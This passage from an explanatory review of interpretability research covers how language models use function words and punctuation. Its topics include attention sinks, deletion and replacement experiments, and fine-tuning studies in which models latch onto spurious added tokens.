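The system's training data consisted of children's stories, textbook-style material and code, and the scored tokens came from random Wikipedia passages. In the OPT, Phi and Llama model families, determiners (words such as "the" and "this") and punctuation had the lowest losses, while nouns had some of the highest.

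Razzhigaev and colleagues suggest that models use these minor words to aggregate the meaning of the text so far. Zhang and colleagues' training results offer a possible reason. After "the", a model has to predict a noun from context, so its state at "the" needs to make that context easy to use. At a noun, the state must also represent the noun itself, and the next token is often a grammatical word that takes less context to predict. This explanation fits the ranking, but the reconstruction experiment doesn't test it.

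A poor score doesn't mean that the earlier text is missing from a noun's state. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that different prompts almost always lead to different hidden states at the last token. Two prompts can share a state only if the model's parameters fall in a set that random initialization has zero probability of landing in, and ordinary training doesn't move a model into that set. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same state.

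Later tokens can't affect the state at an earlier position, so the model computes each token's state as if the text ended there. The state at a noun therefore identifies the preceding text just as the state at a comma does, at least in exact arithmetic. The scores from LLM-Microscope measure how easily a trained network can recover the text from these states, which may also indicate how easily later layers can use it.

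Razzhigaev and colleagues then removed different kinds of tokens from two benchmarks. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, and BABILong requires a model to find facts in up to about 4,000 tokens of irrelevant text. The table gives average accuracy over four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Tokens removed | MMLU | BABILong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 38.7% |
| Articles | 39.3% | 37.3% |
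| Punctuation | 39.2% | 34.8% |
| Stop words (common function words) | 35.1% | 32.9% |
| Stop words and punctuation | 34.1% | 31.6% |
| Tokens chosen by GPT-4o | 38.0% | 34.2% |

Guessing would score 25% on MMLU, so removing stop words eliminated about a third of the models' advantage over guessing. Some of that loss may be reasonable, because words such as "before" and "not" can determine the right answer. GPT-4o was told to remove all stop words and punctuation only if this did not alter the meaning, and otherwise to remove just those that contributed least, so some of its deletions may still have affected the meaning. The results can't show that function tokens matter more than others without a comparison that removes the same number of content tokens.

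Determiners were among the best tokens for reconstructing earlier text, yet removing every "a", "an" and "the" lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point. On BABILong, Llama-3-8B scored 38.9% without these articles and 38.8% with them. If the model had stored information at articles, it could apparently store most of what it needed elsewhere when they were removed.

### Attention sinks and large activations

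Some function tokens attract far more attention than their meaning seems to justify. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) calls such tokens attention sinks. Each layer runs many parallel attention calculations, called heads. In LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of heads. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues found that almost 80% of all attention in a typical Llama 405B prompt goes to the special token that marks the start of the text.

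Sinks can also form at line breaks, full stops, commas and words such as "the", "is", "of" and "in", according to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026). The same positions often have massive activations, meaning a few numbers in the hidden state are hundreds or thousands of times larger than usual.

The first token can attend only to itself, so it gathers no context and its state stays the same whatever text follows. Attention to it must therefore have some purpose other than retrieving information about the text, and researchers disagree about what that purpose is.

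One explanation is that a head's attention weights must add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to contribute must still attend to some position. If that position has a tiny value vector, the head adds almost nothing to the hidden state. Barbero and colleagues found such a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B. It attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start token. Among the tokens they examined, the start token had the smallest value vector and the apostrophe had the largest.

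Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks also prevent over-mixing. Attention repeatedly blends information from different positions, and with enough layers the hidden states could become too similar to be useful. A head that attends to the start token blends in little information. To test this in Gemma, they changed one word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", with and without the start token. The change affected the other hidden states much more when the start token was missing. Sinks may therefore make a model less sensitive to small edits. However, removing the start token also gives Gemma an unusual input, so the comparison doesn't isolate the sink's effect.

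Their theory predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. They confirmed the first prediction with the Llama 3.1 family and the second with small models they trained themselves.

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) attributes attention sinks to one layer rather than to the requirement that attention weights add up to one. In that layer, the first token's hidden state suddenly grows and takes on almost the same direction for every input. Attention sinks appear in the layers that follow.

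Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, describe how these large values arise and disappear. They count the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer as separate steps, so Llama 2 7B has 64 steps. Step 4 adds huge values to a few channels at certain tokens. These values persist because each later step adds its output to the existing hidden state. Step 62 then cancels them by adding values of similar size and opposite sign.

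Before each step, normalisation divides a hidden state by a measure of its size. In an invented example, two channels hold 1,000 and −500 and the rest hold values near 1. After the division, the others are about a thousandth of the largest value, so differences between texts almost vanish. The result is a nearly constant vector that attention heads can learn to use as a sink.

Attention sinks don't require large values, though. When Sun and colleagues changed the normalisation in models they trained, the massive activations disappeared but the sinks remained. They could also suppress either one without making the model worse at predicting text. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports a similar result. A gate on attention halved the largest hidden values without clearly changing the share of attention on the first token, and another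 design reduced them by 60% without lowering that share. The single-layer account may still be right about existing models, but other models can form sinks in other ways.

These findings weaken an argument that Zhang and colleagues make for their hypothesis. They cite the large activations at first tokens, full stops and line breaks as a sign that function tokens retrieve information from context. Sun and colleagues' results suggest that a state with such extreme values gives the next step nearly the same input whatever the text contains, so it is a poor place to store context. Only a few tokens in a text have these values, so other full stops and commas could still store information.

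High attention to a comma could therefore mean that a head is either retrieving stored context or adding nothing. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) suggests looking for positions with high attention and a small value vector, since these are likely to be sinks. DeepSeek-V4 has a learned sink parameter for unused attention, but this doesn't fully solve the problem because its first token can still receive substantial attention.

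### Stored information and the word itself

In the sentence "The committee approved the plan, but the mayor refused," a researcher might reconstruct the first clause from the model's internal state at the comma. Yet without the comma, the model could gather the same information at "but".

Observation and steering can show that a position contains information and that later computation can use it. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) likewise concludes that function tokens contribute through their hidden states, although the effects of replacing these tokens differ between models. Testing whether the word itself matters requires changing the word while leaving the model a position where it can store the same information.

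## What happens when tokens are deleted, replaced or inserted

Researchers have edited only the function tokens in a text to see whether the output depends on them. The result depends heavily on what replaces the missing token and on what the researchers compare the damage with.

### Removing words until the answer changes

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, introduced a method called input reduction:

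1. Estimate each word's leave-one-out score, using the probability of the original prediction.
2. Remove the least important word.
3. Repeat with the shortened text, and stop before the prediction changes.

Input reduction deletes words from a model's input, and the words left often made no sense, although researchers had expected them to be the ones that mattered. In one example, an older, recurrent model had to answer "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a paragraph about Tesla. When the question was cut to the single word "did", the model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. On average, questions of this kind shrank to 2.27 words.

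People's score fell from 80.58 to 31.72 out of 100 when they answered the shortened questions. When asked to choose between a shortened question and one of the same length with words removed at random, they picked each about half the time.

In another example, a paragraph gave the practice grounds of two football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos. The first word deleted from the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" was "Broncos", the only word that identified the team. The model's confidence stayed near 0.9 through several more deletions.

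The word "did" was sufficient for the Tesla answer by ERASER's definition, but the model may not have relied on it when it read the whole question. The paragraph was still in the input and may have suggested the same answer for almost any question. Feng and colleagues attribute the short fragments to overconfidence, since ordinary training never teaches a model to have low confidence on fragments. When they fine-tuned the model to have low confidence on reduced questions, the average fragment grew from 2.27 to 4.97 words, with no loss of accuracy on normal questions. So the length of the fragment depends partly on how a model handles nonsensical questions.

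*Explaining Math Word Problem Solvers* (2023) applied the method to a small model that turns arithmetic problems into equations. A median of 68.1% of the words were removed before the model produced a wrong equation. One problem was reduced to "his number0 each his number1 many", and the model still produced the correct equation with 99% confidence. Most of those words are function words, but "each" may indicate the operation, and the search keeps any fragment that happens to preserve the output.

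Later researchers have shortened text for generative models in similar ways. *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025) found that pruning tokens from prompts with worked examples could even improve performance. Singh and Hakkani-Tür (2026), in *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?*, pruned the reasoning that Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B wrote for school maths problems. At each step, they deleted the token whose removal left the highest joint probability for the remaining reasoning and the answer. They sorted the tokens of 1,000 solutions by type and compared each type's survival with deletion at a uniform rate:

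- Equations and mathematical symbols survived much longer than average.
- Pronouns and other referring words were among the first to go.
- Grammatical words disappeared at close to the uniform rate.

This does not suggest that the two models rely especially on grammatical words in their reasoning. But the joint probability is an imperfect measure of reliance, because deleting a token also removes its own probability from the product. The method therefore tends to delete surprising tokens and keep predictable ones. When Singh and Hakkani-Tür used only the probability of the answer, the method still kept symbols longest and deleted referring words early, but most token types moved closer to the uniform rate.

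They also found that a token's importance changes as the text around it shrinks. A ranking made from the full text predicted later deletions less well than a ranking recalculated as tokens were removed. Feng and colleagues had seen an extreme case in which "advertisement" was the most important word in a question at one step of deletion and the least important at the next.

### Deleting function words from prompts

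Some tools delete function words to make prompts shorter and cheaper. *Lexical Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (2026) justifies this by arguing that these words are frequent and each carry little information. But Razzhigaev and colleagues found that removing them lowered accuracy on two benchmarks. The effect also varies by word. In *An Empirical Study on Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (2025), removing every "the" had almost no effect on question answering, while removing "a" made the answers worse. Removing the same word did more damage in longer texts.

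The study suggests that models store intermediate results at words with little meaning. That would not explain why "a" should be a better place to store them than "the". Alternatively, "a" may carry more meaning than it seems to, since "a few people came" and "few people came" mean different things.

Deleting a token removes both the word and its position in the text, while masking it removes only the word. *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026) compares the two in models trained on altered versions of English. It uses BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. Deleting function words generally lowered accuracy more than masking them did. Apparently, marking where a function word stood helped the models somewhat, even when the word itself was hidden.

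### Replacing function tokens and content tokens

None of these deletion tests removed an equal number of content words for comparison. Dangal and Shakya added such a control in July 2026, in an experiment on Wikipedia text:

1. They chose a content word as the target and recorded the probability that the model gave it.
2. They took a window of tokens before the target, from 5 to 105 tokens long.
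3. They replaced every preposition in the window with a line break and measured the target's probability again. They did the same with articles and with punctuation marks.
4. As a control, they replaced an equal number of randomly chosen content tokens.

The table shows the average fall in the target's probability, followed by the share of window lengths at which the fall was larger for function tokens than for the control.

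| Tokens replaced | GPT-2 | LLaMA-3.2-1B | OPT-1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositions | 0.028; 35% | 0.012; 0% | 0.088; 76% |
| Articles | 0.022; 35% | 0.020; 38% | 0.054; 10% |
| Punctuation | 0.009; 0% | 0.009; 5% | 0.026; 0% |

Replacing function tokens lowered the target's probability in every model, but replacing content tokens usually lowered it at least as much. Prepositions in OPT-1.3B are the one clear exception. With a window of 50 tokens, replacing them lowered the probability by 0.094, compared with 0.063 for content tokens. Replacing punctuation almost never lowered the probability more than the control did in any model.

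Even the OPT result of 76% is weaker evidence than it appears. Each window contains all the shorter ones, so the 21 window lengths are not independent tests. The control may also become weaker as the window grows, because a random choice from a long window will often miss the content words closest to the target, while the experiment always replaces the closest prepositions. Consistent with this, the control's effect in OPT was 0.126 with a window of 5 tokens and less than 0.1 with every longer window, even though it replaced more tokens in the longer windows.

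Dangal and Shakya point out two further weaknesses. A line break is not a neutral substitute, because it has its own structural role. When they repeated the experiment with identical settings, some estimates of the average damage also differed by a factor of two. For windows of 30 tokens or more, the gap between OPT's prepositions and the control was mostly between 0.01 and 0.03, which is small compared with that variation. They report statistically significant results for windows of 20 to 40 tokens, but in their own figures the control did slightly more damage at 25 tokens.

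One proposed explanation is that the models differ because of how they represent word order and how many layers they have. OPT and GPT-2 add a learned vector for each position in the text, while LLaMA builds the distance between tokens into its attention calculation. On this account, LLaMA doesn't need prepositions to keep track of position, and GPT-2 has too few layers to make much use of them. Three models are too few to test this, because they also differ in size and training data.

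### Inserting commas and redirecting attention

If function tokens help a model keep track of context, adding some might improve its predictions. Dangal and Shakya inserted commas into the text before the target. As a control, they inserted random content tokens at random positions. Their most successful rule put a comma between any two neighbouring content words.

With a window of 80 tokens, the commas lowered the target's probability in GPT-2 by 0.007, and the random tokens lowered it by 0.029. The commas therefore did less harm than random words, which is not the same as helping. (A table caption in the paper gives the signs the opposite meaning, but then the random words would have helped more than the commas.)

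The evidence of a benefit is better for LLaMA-3.2-3B. With a window of 50 tokens, inserted commas moved the target up by an average of 3,294 places in a ranking of the model's about 128,000 possible next tokens, compared with 280 places for the control. The corresponding changes in probability were around 0.00001, too small to affect most outputs.

Commas inserted every 10 or 20 tokens worked less well, and Dangal and Shakya conclude that commas help when they fall at clause boundaries. But their rule doesn't find clause boundaries, and would turn "The old stone bridge collapsed" into "The old, stone, bridge, collapsed". The control also used different positions from the commas, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the comma from the effect of its position.

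They then left the text unchanged and made the models attend more to the function tokens already in it. In all layers and heads, they added a fixed number to the score of every article, preposition and punctuation mark before the softmax that produces the attention weights. The largest addition raised average attention to these tokens by 16–24%, measured at a distance of five tokens.

The attention change brought no consistent benefit. GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no significant improvement. OPT-1.3B improved slightly at short distances and got slightly worse at long ones, for a total effect of about zero. LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse, but that result comes from only two runs. Dangal and Shakya base their conclusion about hidden states on the contrast between an inserted comma, which creates a new hidden state, and the attention change, which only makes later positions take more from existing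 ones.

The failure counts against using high attention as a sign of reliance, but it is weaker evidence about the hidden states. Pushing every head in the same direction could help in some heads and do harm in others, so that the effects cancel out. Dangal and Shakya also did not check whether attention rose at the longer distances where they looked for an effect.

### Whether the decisive word accounts for the model's preference

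Another approach is to change only the word that should decide the answer. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (Prins, Punzo and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of sentences such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". One prompt labelled the first sentence grammatical and the second ungrammatical, and the other swapped the sentences. A model passed if the correct prompt was more predictable to it overall.

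To see where the preference came from, they calculated the perplexity of every token, which is one divided by the probability the model gave it:

perplexity of token i = 1 / p(token i | earlier tokens)

They matched the tokens of the two prompts and took the absolute difference in perplexity for each pair. The decisive words' share is the sum of their differences divided by the sum over all tokens. If the differences total 30 for "herself" and "himself" and 20 for all the other tokens, the share is 30/50, or 0.6.

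Four open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters often passed tests of gender agreement and ambiguity even though the decisive words did not account for most of the difference. Prins and colleagues infer that the models use cues other than those expected. On sentences about stereotypes, the final full stops also contributed to the difference. When a model gives a full stop a low probability, it may have predicted that the sentence would continue.

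The low shares could have other explanations. Each prompt contains both sentences, and most of the words in the second repeat the first. A word is usually easier to predict the second time, so "can't" could have a different perplexity in the two prompts because the sentences changed places. The decisive word can also cause a difference at the full stop, if "himself" made the model expect more text. And perplexity gives far more weight to unlikely words. A fall in probability from 0.001 to 0.0005 raises perplexity by 1,000, while a fall from 0.9 to 0.1 raises it by about 9. Prins and colleagues chose perplexity because this makes the spikes at wrong words stand out, but a rare word elsewhere in the sentence can produce a spike too.

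They also report a second measure, the average share of a decisive word minus the share of a typical token. By this measure, decisive words explained at most about half of the difference on the two BLiMP tasks, and sometimes all of it on ambiguous sentences. But when a pair has two decisive words, such as "herself" and "himself", their shares can't add up to more than 1, so their average can't exceed 0.5 and a score of about half is close to the maximum. In a check with nonsense words, where one real word was the only meaningful difference, the score also stopped close to this limit.

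The method measures how well the model predicts each token, so it shows which predictions a changed word affects, but not which earlier tokens the model used to make them.

### Masking punctuation, keywords and names in code

Syntax tokens are more likely to matter in program code, because brackets and separators determine how a program works. In *Probing Pretrained Models of Source Codes*, Troshin and Chirkova (2022) tested PLBART, a code model with 140 million parameters. They trained simple classifiers to read properties of the code from the model's hidden states, such as whether a variable had been declared before its use. Then they changed the code by replacing punctuation with the word "MASK", doing the same to keywords such as `for` and `if`, or renaming variables and functions to `var1`, `var2` and so on.

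Masking punctuation lowered performance the most on every task except guessing a variable's name, where renaming lowered it more. With punctuation masked, PLBART did about as well as or worse than BERT, which was trained on ordinary text. Masking keywords had little effect.

The three changes remove different amounts of information. In the code that Wang and colleagues studied, brackets, separators and operators made up just over half of all tokens, so masking them removes far more of a program than masking keywords does. Renaming removes even less, since the placeholders still show which names are the same. Some tasks also require the punctuation. One task, estimating how deeply a program's parts are nested, would be hard for a person too if the brackets were missing. The experiment shows that these hidden states depend on punctuation, but much of that dependence is reasonable.

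*Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues, 2025) used Integrated Gradients to find the most important token when the model CodeBERT identified a programming language. Human judges thought that this token explained the prediction by itself in only 24.3% of cases. For example, a `<` might be a comparison or the start of a PHP block. The judges rated how convincing the token was to a person, so the low figure doesn't show that the attribution was wrong.

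Sharma and colleagues also grouped hidden states into clusters and measured how much the clusters changed after edits that kept the program's meaning. On a scale where 0 means no change, renaming scored about 0.33 and reordering statements scored up to 0.47. They had discarded very frequent tokens such as `{` and `;` to keep the clusters informative, so these scores don't cover the most common syntax tokens.

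The importance of names also depends on the test. Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, trained classifiers on the hidden states of five models with 2 to 12 billion parameters to recognise a variable's role, such as counting steps or keeping the best value found so far. Giving the variable a neutral name lowered the classifiers' scores by only 0.6 to 1.7 points, to between 87.8 and 88.7, where 50 is chance. The score of a classifier that saw only the name fell from 60.2 to 49.2. The hidden states therefore contained information about the role that did not come from the variable's name, though the other names and comments in the program remained. Misleading names could still change what a model writes about a program, because the model may not use all the information in its hidden states.

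### Zeroing hidden states at punctuation marks

All the edits so far change the input text. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) instead changed the hidden states at the text's full stops and question marks. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a DeepSeek model and Gemma on short logic puzzles such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?", to be answered "true", "false" or "unknown". After fine-tuning, all three models scored between 93% and 96%.

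At each layer, the necessity test set the hidden states at the punctuation marks to zero and kept all the others. The sufficiency test kept the hidden states at the punctuation marks and set all the others to zero.

| Model | Layers where punctuation was sufficient | Layers where it was both necessary and sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (12 layers) | The last five | The last five |
| DeepSeek | First and last | First |
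| Gemma | 12, 15 and 17 | None |

In GPT-2, the full stops were necessary but not sufficient in the first five layers. In the last five layers, the question mark was necessary and sufficient by itself.

The question mark is also the last token of the puzzle, so its state has to contain the answer by the end, as the state at Gemma's final line break did in the steering experiments. If models differ in which token comes last, or in which position supplies the answer, they could appear to differ in how they use punctuation. Chauhan and colleagues did not run the two tests on other kinds of token, so their results can't show that punctuation is special.

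Chauhan and colleagues took a puzzle that began "Dave is nice." and replaced the model's internal state at the first full stop with the state from a puzzle that began "Ben is purple." They then asked whether Ben was purple. In DeepSeek, the swap produced the second puzzle's answer about 20% of the time in most layers and about 60% of the time in layer 4. The effect also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2, but there was almost none in Gemma. At around the same layer in GPT-2 and DeepSeek, swapping the states at the sentence's words stopped having much effect. This suggests that both models had by then copied information from the sentence to the full stop.

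A set of tokens that is sufficient by itself can also stop being sufficient when more of the text is restored. In layer 4 of GPT-2, keeping only the question mark preserved most of the accuracy. When Chauhan and colleagues restored other tokens but left the full stops at zero, accuracy fell, and it fell further as they restored more. They suggest that the other tokens dilute the information at the question mark.

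### Blanking a word and blanking a hidden state

Deleting a comma from the text and zeroing the hidden state at the comma can give opposite results, because deletion removes the token before the model runs, while zeroing removes what the model has computed at that position during the run.

If a researcher deletes the comma from "The committee approved the plan, but the mayor refused", the model can gather information about the first clause at "but" instead. If the researcher keeps the comma but sets its state to zero in a middle layer, everything that earlier layers stored there is lost, and only the remaining layers can make up for it. The model might therefore give the same answer without the comma but a wrong one when the comma's state is set to zero. That would mean the model uses the comma's position for storage but doesn't need the comma itself.

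Deleting a word such as "not" changes the meaning of the sentence. But zeroing the word's hidden state in a late layer may have no effect, because earlier layers have already copied the negation to other positions.

Vasson and colleagues found that a model's information about a variable in code can be stored at a later token rather than at the variable itself. They edited programs so that a variable lost its role, then tested whether a classifier could tell the original from the edited version. The classifier was right 50 to 59% of the time when it used the hidden state at the variable, where chance is 50%, and 79 to 92% of the time when it used the state at the end of the statement. In a line such as `min = x`, the model processes `min` before `x`, so the state at `min` can't yet reflect the value it will receive. Zeroing the state at the end of the statement could therefore destroy information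 about the variable, even if the token there had no importance of its own.

Replacing a token, as Dangal and Shakya did, falls between the two because it changes the token but keeps a position in the same place. But models may also store context at line breaks, so the small effect of replacing punctuation with line breaks is compatible with two explanations. The models may not have needed the punctuation marks, or they may have used the line breaks in the same way.

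## Training experiments that create dependence on a few tokens

Researchers study how a model comes to depend on a token by adding that token to the training data, pairing it with one answer, and testing the trained model on inputs with and without the token. Deletion experiments can show that a finished model depends on certain tokens, but not how the dependence arose.

### Why training rewards a predictive token

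Suppose a model is trained to label 1,000 film reviews as positive or negative. By chance, the word "Tuesday" appears in 450 of the 500 positive reviews and 50 of the 500 negative ones. The word has nothing to do with a film's quality, so its correlation with positive reviews is spurious.

The simplest model that can use the word is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + wt))

Here p is the predicted probability that the review is positive, and t is 1 if the review contains "Tuesday" and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts b and w to reduce the loss, which falls as the predicted probability of the correct label rises. For one review, the slope of the loss with respect to w is (p − y) × t, where y is 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one.

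If b and w start at zero, p is 0.5 for every review. Each of the 450 positive reviews with "Tuesday" contributes −0.5 to the slope and each of the 50 negative ones contributes +0.5, for a total of −200. Training moves w opposite to the slope, so w rises. It stops rising when p matches the share of positive reviews in each group, which is 0.9 for reviews with "Tuesday" and 0.1 for the rest. By then w is about 4.4, the average loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.33, and the model is right 90% of the time, although it has learned nothing about films.

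The word also has to be rarer in negative reviews. If "Tuesday" appeared in 90% of those too, the contributions would cancel out and w would stay at zero.

A model that reads the whole review can also learn from words such as "dull" and "superb". Once it gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, a review containing "Tuesday" changes the slope by only 0.01 instead of 0.5. How much the model relies on "Tuesday" therefore depends on how quickly it learns better evidence and how many reviews it remains unsure about when using that evidence.

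### Cue words in an argument task

*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) tested whether BERT could choose which of two assumptions makes a given reason support a given claim. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. BERT's best run scored 77%, close to the 80% average for people without training in the task.

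The word "not" appeared in only one of the two assumptions in 64% of the examples, and that assumption was correct 61% of the time. Choosing the assumption with "not" and guessing in the other examples would score 0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5, or about 57%. On the test questions alone, the same rule would score only about 52%. So "not" can't explain BERT's result by itself, but Niven and Kao found many weaker cues, including "is", "do", "are" and "cannot".

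Niven and Kao then trained BERT on the assumptions alone, without the claim or the reason, and its best run scored 71%. Adding the reason alone raised the best score by four points, and adding the claim alone raised it by two. They add these gains to the 71% and conclude that cues account for the entire 77%. That sum is rough because each figure is the best of 20 runs. The median score fell when they added either the reason or the claim.

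The balanced test is more convincing. It pairs each example with a copy that has the claim negated and the correct answer reversed, so every cue word appears equally often in right and wrong assumptions. On this test, BERT's best run fell to 53% and its average to 50%, which is chance.

BERT had only 1,210 training examples for this task, but larger datasets contain similar cues. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) cites earlier findings that "nobody" and "no" predict the label "contradiction" in a large set of sentence pairs, and "did not" predicts it in a fact-checking dataset. People asked to write a false statement probably often negate a true one.

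### One added token during fine-tuning

In natural data, a cue word usually comes with other differences between the classes. Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues avoided this problem in *LoRA Users Beware* (2025) by adding their own cues.

They fine-tuned models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap method that leaves the original weights W unchanged and trains a small addition to them:

W′ = W + BA

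If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. In an adapter of rank r, B has r columns and A has r rows, so rank 1 adds 8,192 trainable numbers and rank 64 adds 524,288.

The experiments covered three model families (Snowflake Arctic, OpenELM and Llama 3) and four datasets: film reviews, financial news, commonsense questions and short biographies labelled by occupation. The researchers varied:

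- the share of one class's examples that they altered (0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%);
- the amount they added to each example (a single item, or 5% or 10% of the text's length);
- the kind of item (a date, a country name or an HTML tag) and its position;
- the adapter's rank (1, 16, 32 or 64).

In these experiments, "one token" means a single added item, although most tokenizers would split a date such as "2014-09-25" into several tokens. The dates also varied between examples, so the models learned to respond to dates in general.

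In the most extreme case, a date appeared in every training example of one class and in no example of the other. The researchers then put a date in each of the 25,000 test reviews.

| Training | Predicted class 0 | Predicted class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No added dates | 14,003 | 10,997 |
| Dates in class 0 | 24,686 | 314 |
| Dates in class 1 | 512 | 24,488 |

In the two cases, 98.7% and 98.0% of the predictions were for the class whose training examples had contained dates. Because the test set contains equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, accuracy must have been about 50%.

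### Accuracy with and without the token

For most of their experiments, Mateos Salles and colleagues instead report the gap between accuracy with the added items and accuracy without them. In this test, the items appear only in the class they were tied to in training, so they help the model. (The paper calls the gap "accuracy degradation", but a positive number means that the items raised accuracy.)

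The table gives the gap in percentage points when half of one class's examples contained added dates equal to 10% of their length. The last column gives the largest gap possible in this test. On film reviews, a model that chose that class only when it saw a date would get half of the class's examples right with the dates and none right without them, which is a gap of 25 points averaged over the two classes. With five possible answers, the largest possible gap is 10 points.

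| Dataset and model | Rank 1 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, Arctic (22 million parameters) | 20.14 | 8.26 | 6.97 | 25 |
| Film reviews, Arctic (335 million) | 11.61 | 4.59 | 4.02 | 25 |
| Film reviews, OpenELM (3 billion) | 8.64 | 2.03 | 1.19 | 25 |
| Film reviews, Llama 3 (8 billion) | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 25 |
| Commonsense questions, Arctic (22 million) | 9.49 | 10.04 | 9.96 | 10 |
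| Commonsense questions, OpenELM (3 billion) | 4.60 | 9.96 | 8.76 | 10 |
| Commonsense questions, Llama 3 (8 billion) | 3.45 | 3.08 | 2.98 | 10 |

The smallest model reached the limit on commonsense questions, within rounding and sampling error. It apparently almost never chose the altered class correctly without a date.

The gaps on film reviews shrink as the rank rises, and Mateos Salles and colleagues conclude that higher ranks make models more robust to heavy injection. But the gap also shrinks if a model gets better at labelling reviews without dates, because dates then have fewer mistakes to correct. If a model labels 96% of the undated reviews in the altered class correctly, dates can add at most one point, even if they completely control its predictions. Llama 3's gap of 0.95 could therefore reflect either weak or total reliance on dates. Adding a date to every review, as in the extreme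 case, would distinguish the two.

When only one item was added, raising the rank often had the opposite effect. On film reviews, the gap for the larger Arctic model grew from 0.67 points at rank 1 to 3.00 at rank 64 for country names, and from 0.74 to 2.84 for HTML tags, but it fell from 4.21 to 3.62 for dates.

The dependence also appears without LoRA. When Mateos Salles and colleagues updated all of a model's weights, the 3-billion-parameter OpenELM model had a gap of 14.79 points on film reviews, larger than with any adapter in the table. A much larger Mistral model, with 24 billion parameters, still had a gap of 12.26 points with an adapter. Longer training reduced the gap for the smallest Arctic model at rank 1 from 20.14 points after 500 steps to 5.27 after 30,000.

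The researchers also suggest low attention entropy as a warning sign. Entropy measures how evenly attention is spread, and they found it was at least 5% lower for reviews with added dates. But their published examples compare two different reviews, and the one without dates is much longer. Attention over more tokens can have higher entropy, so length may explain some of the difference.

### A theory of why rank matters

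Mateos Salles (2026), in *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts*, a thesis that builds on these experiments, proposes an explanation for the opposite effects of rank:

1. An added token shifts the model's internal representation of the text by αψ, where ψ is a fixed direction and α is the strength of the shift.
2. An adapter of rank r can use only r directions. For any direction v, a_v(r) is the length of the part of v that lies within those directions, and measures how well the adapter can use v.
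3. The added tokens all push in nearly the same direction, so an adapter of rank 1 can already use ψ almost fully. The text's meaning, u, stands for many directions, so a_u(r) keeps growing with the rank.

If p is the share of examples with an added token, the pull of meaning on training relative to that of the token is roughly:

a_u(r) / (αp × a_ψ(1))

This ratio grows with the rank. Under heavy injection, the model learns the token early and the token's influence fades, so a larger adapter can use its remaining capacity to learn meaning. Mateos Salles argues that with a single token, the shortcut alone brings the loss close to its minimum. A higher rank then lets the model fit the shortcut more exactly.

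The thesis doesn't present this explanation as a formal proof, and parts of it fit the experiments poorly. In the main comparison, half of the altered class's training examples had no added token under either light or heavy injection. The token could not explain their labels, so it is unclear why the token would be enough at one injection level but not the other. And if rank 1 already captures the token's direction, the gap for country names should not have grown more than fourfold by rank 64.

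### Sentence patterns and subject areas

A model can also come to depend on a sentence's grammatical structure. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models link a sequence of parts of speech, such as a verb followed by an adverb and a past participle, with a subject area.

The researchers fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 facts from Wikipedia. Each fact linked two names through a relation, such as a place and its country or a work and its genre. They treated each relation as a subject area and gave it its own sentence pattern, deliberately keeping the wording neutral.

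The researchers then asked the models to complete sentences of five types. The table shows the versions for countries, where the expected answer is "France", and the average accuracy of OLMo-2-7B Instruct over all relations. The last column uses patterns from other subject areas.

| Prompt type | Example | Own area's pattern | Another area's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact (wording from training) | Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with | 0.92 | 0.51 |
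| Synonym | Paris is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to | 0.91 | 0.43 |
| Antonym | Paris is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Disfluent (random words) | Paris operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Paraphrase | One would be correct to state that a fundamental association exists between Paris and | 0.75 | 0.63 |

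The first four types keep the same sequence of parts of speech, while the paraphrase changes it. With the exact wording, accuracy fell from 0.92 to 0.51 when the pattern came from another area. Accuracy fell more for the 1-billion-parameter model, from 0.93 to 0.42, and the 13-billion-parameter model, from 0.94 to 0.40.

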